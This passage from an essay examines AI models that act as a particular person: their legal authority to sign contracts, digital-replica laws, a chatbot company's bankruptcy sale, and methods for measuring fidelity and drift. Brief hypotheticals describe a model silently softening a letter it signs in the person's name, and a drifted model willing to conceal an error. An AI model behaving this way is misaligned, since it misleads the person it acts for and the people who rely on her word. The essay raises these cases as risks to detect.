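If the model signs instead, the first difficulty is that a legal agent has to agree to act under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software doesn't agree to anything in this sense. *Governing AI Agents* reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under American common law, and Kleinberger's textbook on agency (2011) calls the statutory term "electronic agent" oxymoronic.

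American law on electronic commerce treats such software as a tool. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction* contains the central rule that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. A tool's user is generally responsible for its results. So while the biologist was alive, a contract her model signed was in effect signed by her. The act's drafters foresaw programs that learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent when such programs arrived.

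On Tuesday the biologist is dead and no longer using the tool, and it is hard to say what would count as notifying the model of her death. An email from her sister about it may have reached the inbox an hour before the model signed. The shipowner could argue that the biologist had presented the model as acting for her, so her estate should be bound as it would be by an assistant with apparent authority. The estate could reply that she could not be using a tool after her death, and that the company running the model should have stopped it. Although the shipowner's argument relies on an analogy with an assistant, it seems stronger to me, since he had no way of knowing she had died and she chose to let a program sign contracts.

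He can't recover the money from the model. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying AI legal personhood, and a model with no property couldn't pay him in any state. Such laws might also cover the emulation at the fishing port, no matter how strong its moral claims are.

The biologist could limit the problem in advance by making the model's authority to sign contracts expire after a week unless she renews it. Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy, a public register that ties each AI agent to an identified legal person. Software would check the agent's authority each time it acts, and that authority would end as soon as someone entitled to revoke it did so. If the registrar of deaths could trigger the revocation, the model might be unable to sign anything on Tuesday.

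### Who may authorise a replica

Laws on digital replicas mostly cover how a person looks and sounds. New York and California define a digital replica as a highly realistic computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. A model that has the biologist's judgement and prose style falls outside this definition if it only writes letters, but could fall within it if it speaks on the telephone in her voice.

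| Law or proposal | Who may authorise use | How long after death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Whoever acquired the right by contract or will; otherwise heirs holding at least 51% | 40 years |
| California | Whoever acquired the right by contract or will; otherwise relatives holding more than half | 70 years |
| Tennessee | The person; after death, the executor or heirs | 10 years, then until two years of commercial non-use |
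| NO FAKES bill (United States) | The person, then whoever holds the right | Up to 70 years in the 2025 version |
| Denmark's 2025 proposal | The person | 50 years |
| EU AI Act | Not covered; the duty is to disclose | No term |
| China's Civil Code | The person; after death, close relatives can sue | No fixed term |

The New York and California rules in the table cover only dead people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value, which would exclude most biologists. New York's law has separate provisions on replicas of performers (Counsel Stack, *§ 50-F — Right of publicity*) and applies only to people who died on or after 29 May 2021 (Ochoa, *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*). A New York State Senate bill of May 2026 proposed extending the term to 70 years.

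California's law, as amended by *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024), sets minimum damages of $10,000 for an unauthorised replica in a film or recording, with exceptions for uses such as news, satire and scholarship. Its inheritance rules can split control of a replica awkwardly. If the biologist had presented a television series and died without a will, leaving a husband and two children, the husband would hold half the right and each child a quarter. He couldn't authorise a replica alone, and the children couldn't authorise one without him, even if only they knew her views on cod.

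The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. Toolmakers can also be liable if they knowingly distribute software whose main purpose is to produce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A company that sold a talking model of the biologist could therefore be liable, as could the customer who used it.

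The federal NO FAKES bill would create a national right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced it on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). The bill would require online platforms to remove deepfake images that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

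Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to protect ordinary people as well as performers against realistic digital imitations. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one unless this is obvious, and requires those who publish deepfakes to label them, but it doesn't regulate who may authorise a replica. China's Civil Code protects a person's image and voice by requiring consent for their use. The draft rules on human-like AI that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would also have limited the service itself, by barring providers from simulating an elderly user's relatives.

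None of these laws or proposals limits how far an authorised replica may later depart from the person. Suppose the biologist's family licenses a speaking replica to a museum in 2027, and by 2035 it tells visitors that fishing closures never work. The museum would still have its licence, so the family would need a contract term covering drift.

Two other rules come a little closer. California's *Labor Code section 927*, as published by Public.Law, covers living people who let a replica do work they would otherwise have done in person. The contract can be unenforceable if, among other conditions, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. This limits how the replica can be used, but not how its opinions may change. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which Blycha and colleagues cite, lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding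 whether it was defective. It covers harms such as injury and property damage, and would not compensate the biologist's family if her model expressed an opinion she never held.

### What the developer can do without a court

A developer can often change or stop a person model long before a judge could. It decides when to upgrade the underlying model, which can cause drift even if the biologist's notes stay the same. It can also close the account, and it trains the underlying model to refuse certain requests. For example, Gwern reports that OpenAI blocks its chatbots from writing in the style of particular authors, apparently because it fears copyright claims. A filter meant to protect writers from imitation might also stop a writer from running a model of herself.

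Some of this power can help outsiders. If several scientists complain about the biologist's reviews, the developer may be the only party that can stop the model the same day. Gwern would give the developer much less access by running each model on a tamper-proof server. Encrypted connections would let the principal check what software the server is running. This would protect her letters from the company's staff and from government requests to the company. But the company would also find it harder to notice if the model was threatening people, and the server could still shut down if the company ran out of money.

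### When the company fails

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can happen to personal data and AI characters when their operator fails. People used the service to talk to characters for company and entertainment, and it did not build models to act on behalf of the people they were based on. But some of its chatbots imitated real people, including celebrities, according to the complaint summarised in The State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*.

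Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell substantially all its assets free of other parties' claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) lists AI models, training data and private conversations among those assets. Jones also reports that one of the company's chatbots, posing as a therapist during a test, promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me".

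Thirty-nine states and Washington, D.C. asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, while the company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged an appointment but did not require one (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The draft sale contract omitted all nine of the states' conditions on user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company also tried to keep secret who was behind one bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was founded the day before the company put it forward. A judge made the company name the backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. The same article reports that the attorneys general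 counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the brand, apps and AI models among the assets, and says user information will move with the platform so that people keep their characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 are excluded. The court still had to approve the sale, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

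The continuity has some value, since many users would presumably rather keep a character under a new owner than lose it. The exclusion of minors' accounts suggests that outside pressure can change the terms, but the adults whose chats are moving had only a privacy policy to rely on.

A similar sale of the biologist's model would give the buyer her log, which holds years of letters from students and colleagues who never dealt with the company, and a system able to write as her. The buyer would not automatically get her permission to use the system that way. Under the Restatement, a company acting as someone's agent generally loses its authority when it begins a process that will end its existence, and a new owner would need authority from her. If she had died and couldn't give it, the buyer would control a convincing imitation of her without authority to use her name, and the replica statutes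 might not apply if the imitation only wrote letters.

### Limits that replace her values

Outside control is also dangerous, because a company that can make the biologist's model refuse unfair reviews could use the same power to block fair ones that criticise its customers. Gwern objects to ordinary chatbots partly because they serve their owners, and expects people who delegate political decisions to them to rightly suspect that the chatbots' political biases will covertly affect those decisions.

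States can do the same. The register that would stop a dead woman's model from signing contracts would also let whoever ran it silence a living critic's model. If the ministry could set rules on what person models may argue about fisheries, most of the letters they send it might soon support its policy. Even laws meant to protect people from imitation can suppress speech. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the NO FAKES bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

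This is a good reason to limit what a model does to other people and leave its opinions alone. A rule that it must identify itself as a model, keep other people's secrets and get a person's approval before signing a contract would restrict a model of someone who supports closures as much as a model of someone who opposes them, so the developer wouldn't have to decide whether the biologist is right about cod. The people her model deals with should be able to ask for her own answer before they rely on the model's, and to have a human editor reconsider an unfair review.

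Some refusals will still depend on someone's values, because developers and legislators have to decide what counts as a threat or incitement. Developers should at least make these refusals visible to the user. If the biologist's model won't write a harsh letter to the ministry, it can tell her that the company's rules prevent it, and she can write the letter herself. If it instead writes a milder letter and signs her name, the ministry will mistake the company's caution for hers, and she may not find out.

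## How to measure fidelity to one person

Correcting drift in the biologist's model requires distinguishing it from noise. If she supports a quota in June and her model opposes it, the model may have drifted, or she might have answered differently on another day. Even a perfect model would therefore sometimes disagree with her, so a small fall in its score may not be a sign of drift.

### The retest ceiling

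Park and colleagues estimated how consistently their participants answered survey questions by asking them the same questions again two weeks later. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. This figure, called the retest ceiling, is the usual benchmark for a model's accuracy. In the 2026 revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted how each person had answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, using a prompt that left out the person's answers to those questions.

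| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Distance covered from the commonest answer to the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% | None |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Their interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Their interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same material, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 79% |
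| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The model's score of 72.8 is about 92% of the 79.5 obtained by asking the person again, but a program that ignored the individual and always gave the most common answer would still reach 75% by the same division. That program scores 20.2 points below 79.5, and using the interviews and surveys together gains back 13.5 of those points, or about two thirds.

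A model can also score above the retest ceiling. Suppose every question had two options and people gave their usual answer 88% of the time. Two sittings would agree on about 79% of questions (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12), but a model that always gave the usual answer would be right 88% of the time. A model that only reaches the ceiling may therefore still have a lot of room to improve.

More material about a person improves a model of them less than its volume suggests. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* found that models predicted personality answers almost as well from a relevant subset of a person's data as from all of it. Ten letters about closures may therefore improve the biologist's model more than a decade of letters about conference travel.

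Richer data did not improve predictions in economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earned the most money. So a model could match the biologist's stated views on fairness and still mispredict how she would divide a research grant. A test of fidelity should therefore include some real decisions.

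Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They collected the data before founding it, but results from other teams are still a useful check.

### How much of the score comes from the person

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for such checks. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other traits. Participants repeated some of the tasks in the fourth and final survey wave, two weeks after the third. Their earlier answers predicted their repeated ones with an average accuracy of 81.7%. Models given the rest of each person's answers in their prompts averaged 71.7%.

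These figures look much like Park and colleagues' results, but the scoring is more generous because it gives partial credit for close answers. A model that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 83%, and even random answers score well.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) invited people from that dataset back for 19 new studies. These covered 164 outcomes, such as how people felt about hiring algorithms and whether they would share misinformation. With the same partial-credit scoring, random answers scored 62.9%, a model with no information about the person scored 73.4%, and a model with all their earlier answers scored 74.8%. If people would repeat their new answers about as reliably as their old ones, adding the personal data closed only about a sixth of the gap between the model without it and the score people would get by answering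 the same questions again.

The researchers also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had models that did the same. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographics alone, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. If two people answer 2 and 4, a model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is off by the same amount but ranks the two people correctly.

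Peng and colleagues identified five distortions that any builder could look for:

| Distortion | Evidence from the studies | Possible effect on the biologist's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little individuality | Models' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes | It gives the usual expert view of a closure instead of hers |
| Stereotyping | Answers were closer to those of a model with only demographics than to the person's own | It infers her politics from her age and education |
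| Uneven representation | Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics | A similar model of a deckhand works less well |
| Ideological bias | Models trusted other people and technology more than participants did | It welcomes automatic catch monitoring that she distrusts |
| Hyper-rationality | Models answered factual questions correctly when people didn't | It never makes her mistakes with percentages |

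Part of the evidence that the models showed too little individuality is that their answers were closer to the generic model's than to the person's. This test is strict, because people's answers contain noise that even a good model would not match. Park and colleagues' newer simulations still passed a version of it when given interviews and surveys, agreeing with the person on 73% of questions and with a generic simulation on 64%. Simulations given only demographics failed, agreeing with the person on 61% and with the generic simulation on 75%.

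The newer model may explain some of this improvement, but the questions probably matter too. General Social Survey questions resemble the survey answers already in the prompt, while Peng and colleagues deliberately used unfamiliar tasks. Performance remained modest when they tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The model of the biologist will probably do better on another cod quota than on a kind of decision she has never written about.

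*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* helps explain how a model can score well without capturing an individual. The correlations between the models' answers and people's answers were medium to large across one person's answers to different questions, but mostly below 0.30 across different people's answers to the same question. On about half the tasks, the correlations across people were no better than chance. The correlations within one person can be higher because most people rate "I am reliable" above "I start quarrels", so a model of the average person will rank one individual's answers fairly well. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people usually refuse, the refusal rates for five of the models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%.

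Models can predict the average answer well without predicting how individuals differ. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12 experiments from *Twin-2K-500* in which people saw one of two versions of a question. They subtracted the average answer for each version, then checked whether people who answered above average had models that also did. The median correlation was 0.028. In one experiment, changing the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the models' by 0.94, a fairly good match, but the correlation between individuals and their models was 0.003. Those predictions came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Wang and colleagues were testing for what they call statistical substitutability, which means that a model's predictions let researchers question fewer people without losing precision.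 With correlations this low, researchers would need to question almost as many people as they would without the models.

A tester with only one source person can't calculate correlations across people, but can compare the personal model with a generic one. Suppose the generic model matches the biologist on 100 of 150 questions and her own model matches her on 109. Her model gets 20 of the 50 questions that the generic model got wrong right, but gets 11 of the other 100 wrong. It therefore scores 73% overall but only 40% on the 50 questions that test whether it captures her distinctive views. Some of her unusual answers will be slips, so the tester should give more weight to those she repeats.

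### Following one person over time

The biologist won't answer 150 questions every week, so between tests the operator can measure the model's fidelity using her ordinary work, including letters she writes herself and drafts she corrects.

Prediction loss measures how poorly the model predicts her new writing. For each word or part of a word, the operator calculates the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it beforehand. With base-2 logarithms, a word that had a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. A letter about an unfamiliar topic will have a higher loss even if nothing has drifted, so the operator should run the current model and the saved snapshot on the same letters. If the current model's loss is higher, its updates have made it worse at predicting her.

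The measure takes none of her time, but it mostly captures style and vocabulary. Suppose the loss on a 300-word letter averages 2 bits per word, or 600 bits in total. If she wrote "support" but the model favors "oppose" and gives "support" a probability of 10% instead of 90%, the loss rises by only about 3.2 bits, or 0.5%, even though the model has misjudged the point of the letter. Counting the words that a reply shares with hers has a related flaw. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, asked models of one volunteer, who preferred big cities, whether they preferred big or small ones. The model reply that judges ranked highest said that small cities were too slow, which expresses the same preference in almost entirely different words.

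The biologist's edits to the model's drafts better reflect what she cares about. The operator can record how much of each draft the biologist changes before sending it, but the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the changes matter. She may rewrite a ten-word greeting because she is in a good mood, whereas deleting one "not" can reverse a draft's meaning. Counting corrections of fact, manner and judgement separately helps. Even then, a fall in edits could mean that the model has improved, that she has grown tired of checking, or that she has started to write like the model.

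The endorsement rate is the share of the model's drafts that the biologist says she would sign. It can reveal a wrong opinion in perfect prose, but it tends to overstate the model's fidelity because she sees the answer before she judges it. In the resuscitation study by Sim and colleagues, counting the recommendations that people accepted only after reading the agent's reasoning would raise the agent's score from 75% to 87%. A tester can get a benchmark by mixing some of the biologist's own old letters in with the drafts. If she would sign only 85% of those letters, an endorsement rate of 80% for the model's drafts is only five points below the rate for her own writing.

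People close to the person being modeled can also judge replies without knowing who wrote them, but the results depend heavily on who the judges are. Guo and colleagues trained models on ten years of a volunteer's private messages, then asked seven of the volunteer's friends and five strangers to rank the real reply alongside five from models. The friends ranked the real reply first most often, while the strangers preferred one model's replies to the real ones. The strangers had read a short profile of the volunteer, so they were mainly judging whether a reply seemed plausible.

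Friends can also misjudge whether they are talking to the real person. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), people chatted for three minutes and then decided whether they had been talking to someone they knew or to an AI imitation. They accepted the best model as the real person 44% of the time, and the real person only 70.5% of the time. A model's score from such judges therefore needs to be compared with the real person's score, just as survey answers need a retest.

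In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) put the paper's lead author and a model of him in the same chat. Friends who had known him for between two and 13 years talked to both for up to ten minutes, then chose the real one. They chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). The uncertainty range is 43% to 82%, so they may have been guessing or may have been quite good at telling the two apart. Some friends noticed too many emojis, and one was suspicious because the model didn't push back when the friend called it incompetent.

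None of these chats was long enough to reveal drift. Brunet reported in July 2026 that he knew of no published study in which judges interacted with a copy over weeks or months. The closest since then seems to be Wellyanto and colleagues' November experiment, which tested only single short conversations. Brunet's proposed study would run for up to six months and ask judges separately whether they were dealing with a machine, whether it was a bad imitation, and whether it was drifting away from the person. The last question matters most here, and a judge could answer yes even if the imitation had been poor from the start.

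Language models can replace human judges at much lower cost. *TwinVoice* (2025) uses them to score replies for consistent opinions, factual accuracy and style. But if the developer updates the judging model between tests, the change in its scoring could look like drift in the model being tested. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) found that models rating a long record of simulated experience captured the direction of psychological change better than its size. It recommends first checking that the raters are stable. An operator can do this by having the current judge rescore the old answers alongside the new ones.

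### Why moral change matters most

An average score gives every change equal weight, but people consider some changes more important than others. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) found in five experiments that people consider moral traits the most essential part of someone's identity. Memory, especially emotional and autobiographical memory, was also fairly important. Perception and basic thinking skills mattered about as little as physical traits.

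Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people judge identity largely by the faculties that affect social relationships. If a colleague forgets a conference he attended with the biologist, the two can still rely on each other, but a colleague who starts inventing data can't keep the same relationship with anyone. Brunet cites a related study of 248 people caring for patients with neurodegenerative disease. Loss of the moral faculty did more than memory loss to make carers feel that the patient had become someone else, and it best predicted whether their relationship would deteriorate.

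*Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral improvement and moral decline both made someone seem less like the same person than memory loss did. An operator therefore can't ignore a change in the biologist's model just because it made the model kinder. If she gives blunt reviews and her model starts to spare authors' feelings, her colleagues may find it unlike her even if they prefer it.

The philosophical meaning of these findings is disputed. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* discusses an objection by Starmans and Bloom, who argue that this research confuses being the same person with being similar. Someone who becomes cruel is very unlike their former self but still owes their old debts. This objection is serious if the experiments are used to decide who a copy is, but much less so if they are used to measure fidelity, because fidelity is a kind of similarity.

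Short conversations are a poor way to check for moral change. Before testing their model, Wellyanto and colleagues had 30 people imitate one another in groups of three friends, then asked them how they had told who was who. Most groups mentioned word choice, typing habits, diligence and sociability, and few mentioned values. They may have had little chance to disagree about values on topics such as rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper. Still, a model could keep the biologist's favourite phrases and pass a ten-minute chat with her friends even if it had become willing to hide an inconvenient survey, so a tester has to ask about such cases directly.

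### A drift test at six months

Suppose a tester writes 150 yes-or-no questions, 135 about fisheries and 15 about moral choices, such as whether to report a friend's error. The biologist answers them when the model is released, again two weeks later, and again after six months, each time before seeing the model's answers. The operator has kept a snapshot of the model from the release date, and both the snapshot and the updated model answer the same questions. The results below are invented.

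| Answers compared | Matching answers out of 150 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hers at release and two weeks later | 120 | 80.0% |
| Hers at release and six months later | 117 | 78.0% |
| The snapshot's and hers at release | 109 | 72.7% |
| The snapshot's and hers at six months | 108 | 72.0% |
| The updated model's and hers at six months | 94 | 62.7% |

The biologist changed 30 answers in two weeks and 33 in six months, so she shows little sign of change beyond her usual inconsistency. The snapshot still matches her almost as well as it did at release, which supports this.

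Between release and the six-month test, the match between the working model and the biologist fell by ten points, from 72.7% to 62.7%. Some of that fall could be luck in the choice of questions. The sampling error of a rate *p* from *n* questions is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.727 and *n* = 150, this is about 3.6 points, and the rate over all similar questions will usually lie within twice that distance of the measured rate. If the tester had used different questions each time, the error on the difference between the two scores would be about 5.4 points. A ten-point fall is less than twice that, so the result would be inconclusive.

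But the tester used the same questions, which allows a much more precise paired comparison. At six months, the snapshot and the updated model give the same answer to 126 questions, which therefore can't affect the difference between their scores. Of the 24 on which they disagree, the snapshot matches the biologist's current answer on 19 and the updated model matches it on five. If the updates had made no difference to fidelity, each version would match her on about half of the 24. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 19 to five only about once in 150 tests, so the updated model has very probably drifted away from her.

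This conclusion requires the snapshot. If the biologist had changed 50 answers in six months instead of 33, and the updated model had matched her answers in 19 of the 24 disagreements, the model would have changed with her. Resetting it would then make it less faithful, even if its overall score had fallen since release. The two-week retest is just as important, because without it the operator might mistake her usual 30 changes for a change of mind.

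The figure of one in 150 overstates the evidence for general drift because the calculation treats the questions as independent. If 12 of the 19 lost answers are about closing cod fisheries, for example, they may all come from one changed opinion, and the operator would have a good idea of where to look in the log. If the losses are scattered over unrelated subjects, the model may simply have become less reliable. Models can also answer differently from one run to the next, so the tester should run the snapshot twice. If the snapshot changes four answers between runs, the updates probably caused most of the 24 differences, but if it changes 20, the updates may have caused very few.

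The biologist may also remember her answers from two weeks earlier and repeat them, which would make her seem more consistent than she is and make later differences in her answers look more like real change. Rewording the questions reduces this effect but can also change her answers. Asking more questions would reduce chance error, but halving it takes four times as many, and few people would answer 600 questions every six months.

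The tester should also look at the 15 moral questions separately. Suppose four of the 19 lost answers are to moral questions, and the updated model would conceal a friend's error that the biologist would report. Those four answers lower the overall score by only 2.7 points, which is less than its sampling error. If they were the only answers to change, the paired comparison would be inconclusive too, because chance gives a split of four to nothing one time in eight. The operator should show the biologist those four answers anyway and ask whether she would endorse them.

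## Can a model learn as a particular person would?

If six months of updates have moved the biologist's model away from her, the cause may be a batch of unrepresentative letters, which the operator can leave out when retraining. The model may also learn different lessons from the same surveys than she would. In that case, updates will tend to pull it away from her no matter how good the original copy was, and removing letters won't help.

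Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026) that training a model to imitate someone doesn't teach it to learn the way that person does.

### Fixed weights and a changing person

Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. It starts by moving at random, and an update rule keeps changing its weights until it plays well. Someone could then train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the program's next move from the record of its earlier ones, and freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may play much as the program did at any stage in the record. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves and find strategies that aren't in the record, as the program would.

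The teacher program improved by changing its weights, but the imitator's weights are fixed. The imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input. An ideal learner that could consider every possible program would eventually find the teacher's update rule and run it, but training a real network only finds the weights that bring its outputs closest to the teacher's. Byrnes accepts that activations can mimic a few weight updates, but not millions that build on one another.

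People also change over years as they learn. Byrnes thinks language models are good at imitating a person as he is today, and as he is after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not at imitating the process of learning it. Likewise, an archive covering 2010 to 2025 might yield good copies of the biologist as she was at both dates, but not reproduce the learning that will change her by 2035.

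### The linear algebra textbooks

Suppose someone removes linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training text. After training, they put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

A language model produces each token, a word or part of a word, in one pass through a fixed number of layers, each building on the one below. Concepts can build on each other too. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and so on. If a model is given books that teach such a chain, and the chain is longer than its layers can work through, the pass ends before the model reaches the last concept, and the next pass starts with the same weights. A student with the same books might need months, but her brain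 would change as she learned, and she would begin to understand sentences that had meant nothing to her before.

Commenters on LessWrong replied that the model can write notes. Each pass adds a token that the next pass can use, so a model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can take up to 80,000 steps in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and build on it. It also keeps activations from earlier tokens in a cache, which might store a new concept much as changed weights would.

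Byrnes answers that the model's own notes are no different from additional textbook text, so if no textbook can explain eigenvectors within one pass, the notes can't either. The cache is also limited, because each layer can use only what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. A late layer's result can therefore reach the early layers only as written text, and each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits.

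One defender of notes suggested reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. It could train a model to find analogies that work for it, write several explanations of the same idea, and try another explanation when one fails. This might be slow and messy, but the human invention of linear algebra was too. The defender agreed that models were still bad at this in early 2026.

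Much of this disagreement is empirical. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, came close to running Byrnes's experiment. They trained models on text from before 1931, showed them a few Python programs, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a small share, which grew slowly with scale. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example, such as changing a plus sign to a minus to reverse a cipher. That fits Byrnes's prediction so far, but the models were fairly small and had sample programs instead of a textbook.

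*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 1,899 tasks that depend on unfamiliar material, such as the laws of an invented country. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the material, a model solved less than 1%, so models can use some new ideas even when their weights are fixed. The models did worse when they had to discover patterns in data or reason about a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of those tasks on average. The scores date from early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since.

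In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure board game repeatedly and carry lessons forward in notes. In July 2026, practice brought no measurable gain. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. So notes can now support some learning, although this game is much less demanding than a new branch of mathematics.

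Another Epoch AI essay, *the huge potential implications of long context inference*, considers prompts of 10 billion tokens as a route to continual learning. A prompt that long would probably hold everything the biologist has ever read, but it wouldn't answer Byrnes's objection, which is about how much a model can work out from the text in one pass.

Byrnes's limit may matter less for a person model than it first appears. Most of what could change the biologist's mind about cod involves ideas that are already common in training data, such as spawning, quotas and unemployment. A more immediate problem is getting the model to give each new fact the weight she would. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, but it also describes a model, Kimi K2.5, that kept bringing up a stored note about an apple where it wasn't relevant. A person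 model with this fault could keep bringing up a single remark about closures where she wouldn't.

### Turning documents into weight changes

An operator can also change the model's weights. Context distillation, the method that worked best in Saka's experiments, trains a model to answer without a document the way it would with the document in its context. This takes a minute or more per document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork, a second network that processes a document once and produces the weight changes directly.

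For each weight matrix *W* that the method alters, the new matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + α*BA*

where α is a learned scale and *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices that the hypernetwork produces. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* at the smallest size in the main experiments would contain 65,536 between them. Training brings two sets of probabilities as close together as possible:

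p_θ(y | x, c) and p_θ+H(c)(y | x)

The first is the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to question *x* when document *c* is in the prompt. The second is the probability that the altered model gives the same answer without the document. θ stands for the original weights and *H*(*c*) for the changes to them.

On a standard reading test, a small model altered in this way reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. Each update took less than a second.

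But the hypernetwork is trained to reproduce what the model already does with the document in its prompt. If the model can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook in its prompt, the hypernetwork will learn the same failure. Byrnes doesn't count the method as real continual learning. A commenter suggested that much larger weight changes, applied repeatedly, might qualify. Researchers could test this by checking whether the tenth update can build on ideas from the first nine, whereas Charakorn and colleagues mainly tested whether the model could answer questions about a document.

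The same training target causes another problem in the biologist's case. The method moves the model towards what the model would say after reading a new survey, which may differ from what the biologist would say after reading it.

### Imitating the updates

In a separate exchange with Byrnes, a critic proposed training a model to imitate how a person learns. The model would change its weights as it read, and an outer round of training would adjust how it made those changes until its later output matched the person's. A builder could train a hypernetwork on pairs that match something the biologist read with how her letters changed afterwards.

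Byrnes agrees that this could work in principle if the builder starts with a family of learning rules that includes hers. In practice, though, a candidate rule has to run for a long time before anyone can see how well it matches. Byrnes estimates that even ambitious searches over learning rules have covered only about 100 bits of choices, which is tiny compared with a complete learning algorithm.

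Data would also be scarce. Charakorn and colleagues used millions of documents, while fifteen years of letters might contain a few dozen clear changes of mind. The builder would probably have to use data from many people to learn how people generally change, then adjust the result to her. The model could easily end up starting with her opinions but learning as an average person would.

A small experiment gives some evidence that imitation can pick up a learning rule. A commenter trained a network to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training examples lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning up to step 100. Published work on larger tasks hasn't persuaded Byrnes, because a student that has seen its teacher discover a good strategy can repeat it without being able to discover one. Byrnes suggests ending the training record while the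 teacher is still improving, then checking whether the student surpasses everything in the record. One commenter thought a published graph already showed this, but later agreed that the student had probably trained on the teacher's later progress too.

These disputes are empirical, but part of the argument is about what to call "continual learning". Byrnes reserves "real" continual learning for systems that can keep building new concepts on earlier ones, so a model that only accumulates useful notes doesn't qualify. The biologist can ignore that distinction if the model reaches her conclusions by using the notes.

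### What keeps the learning on course

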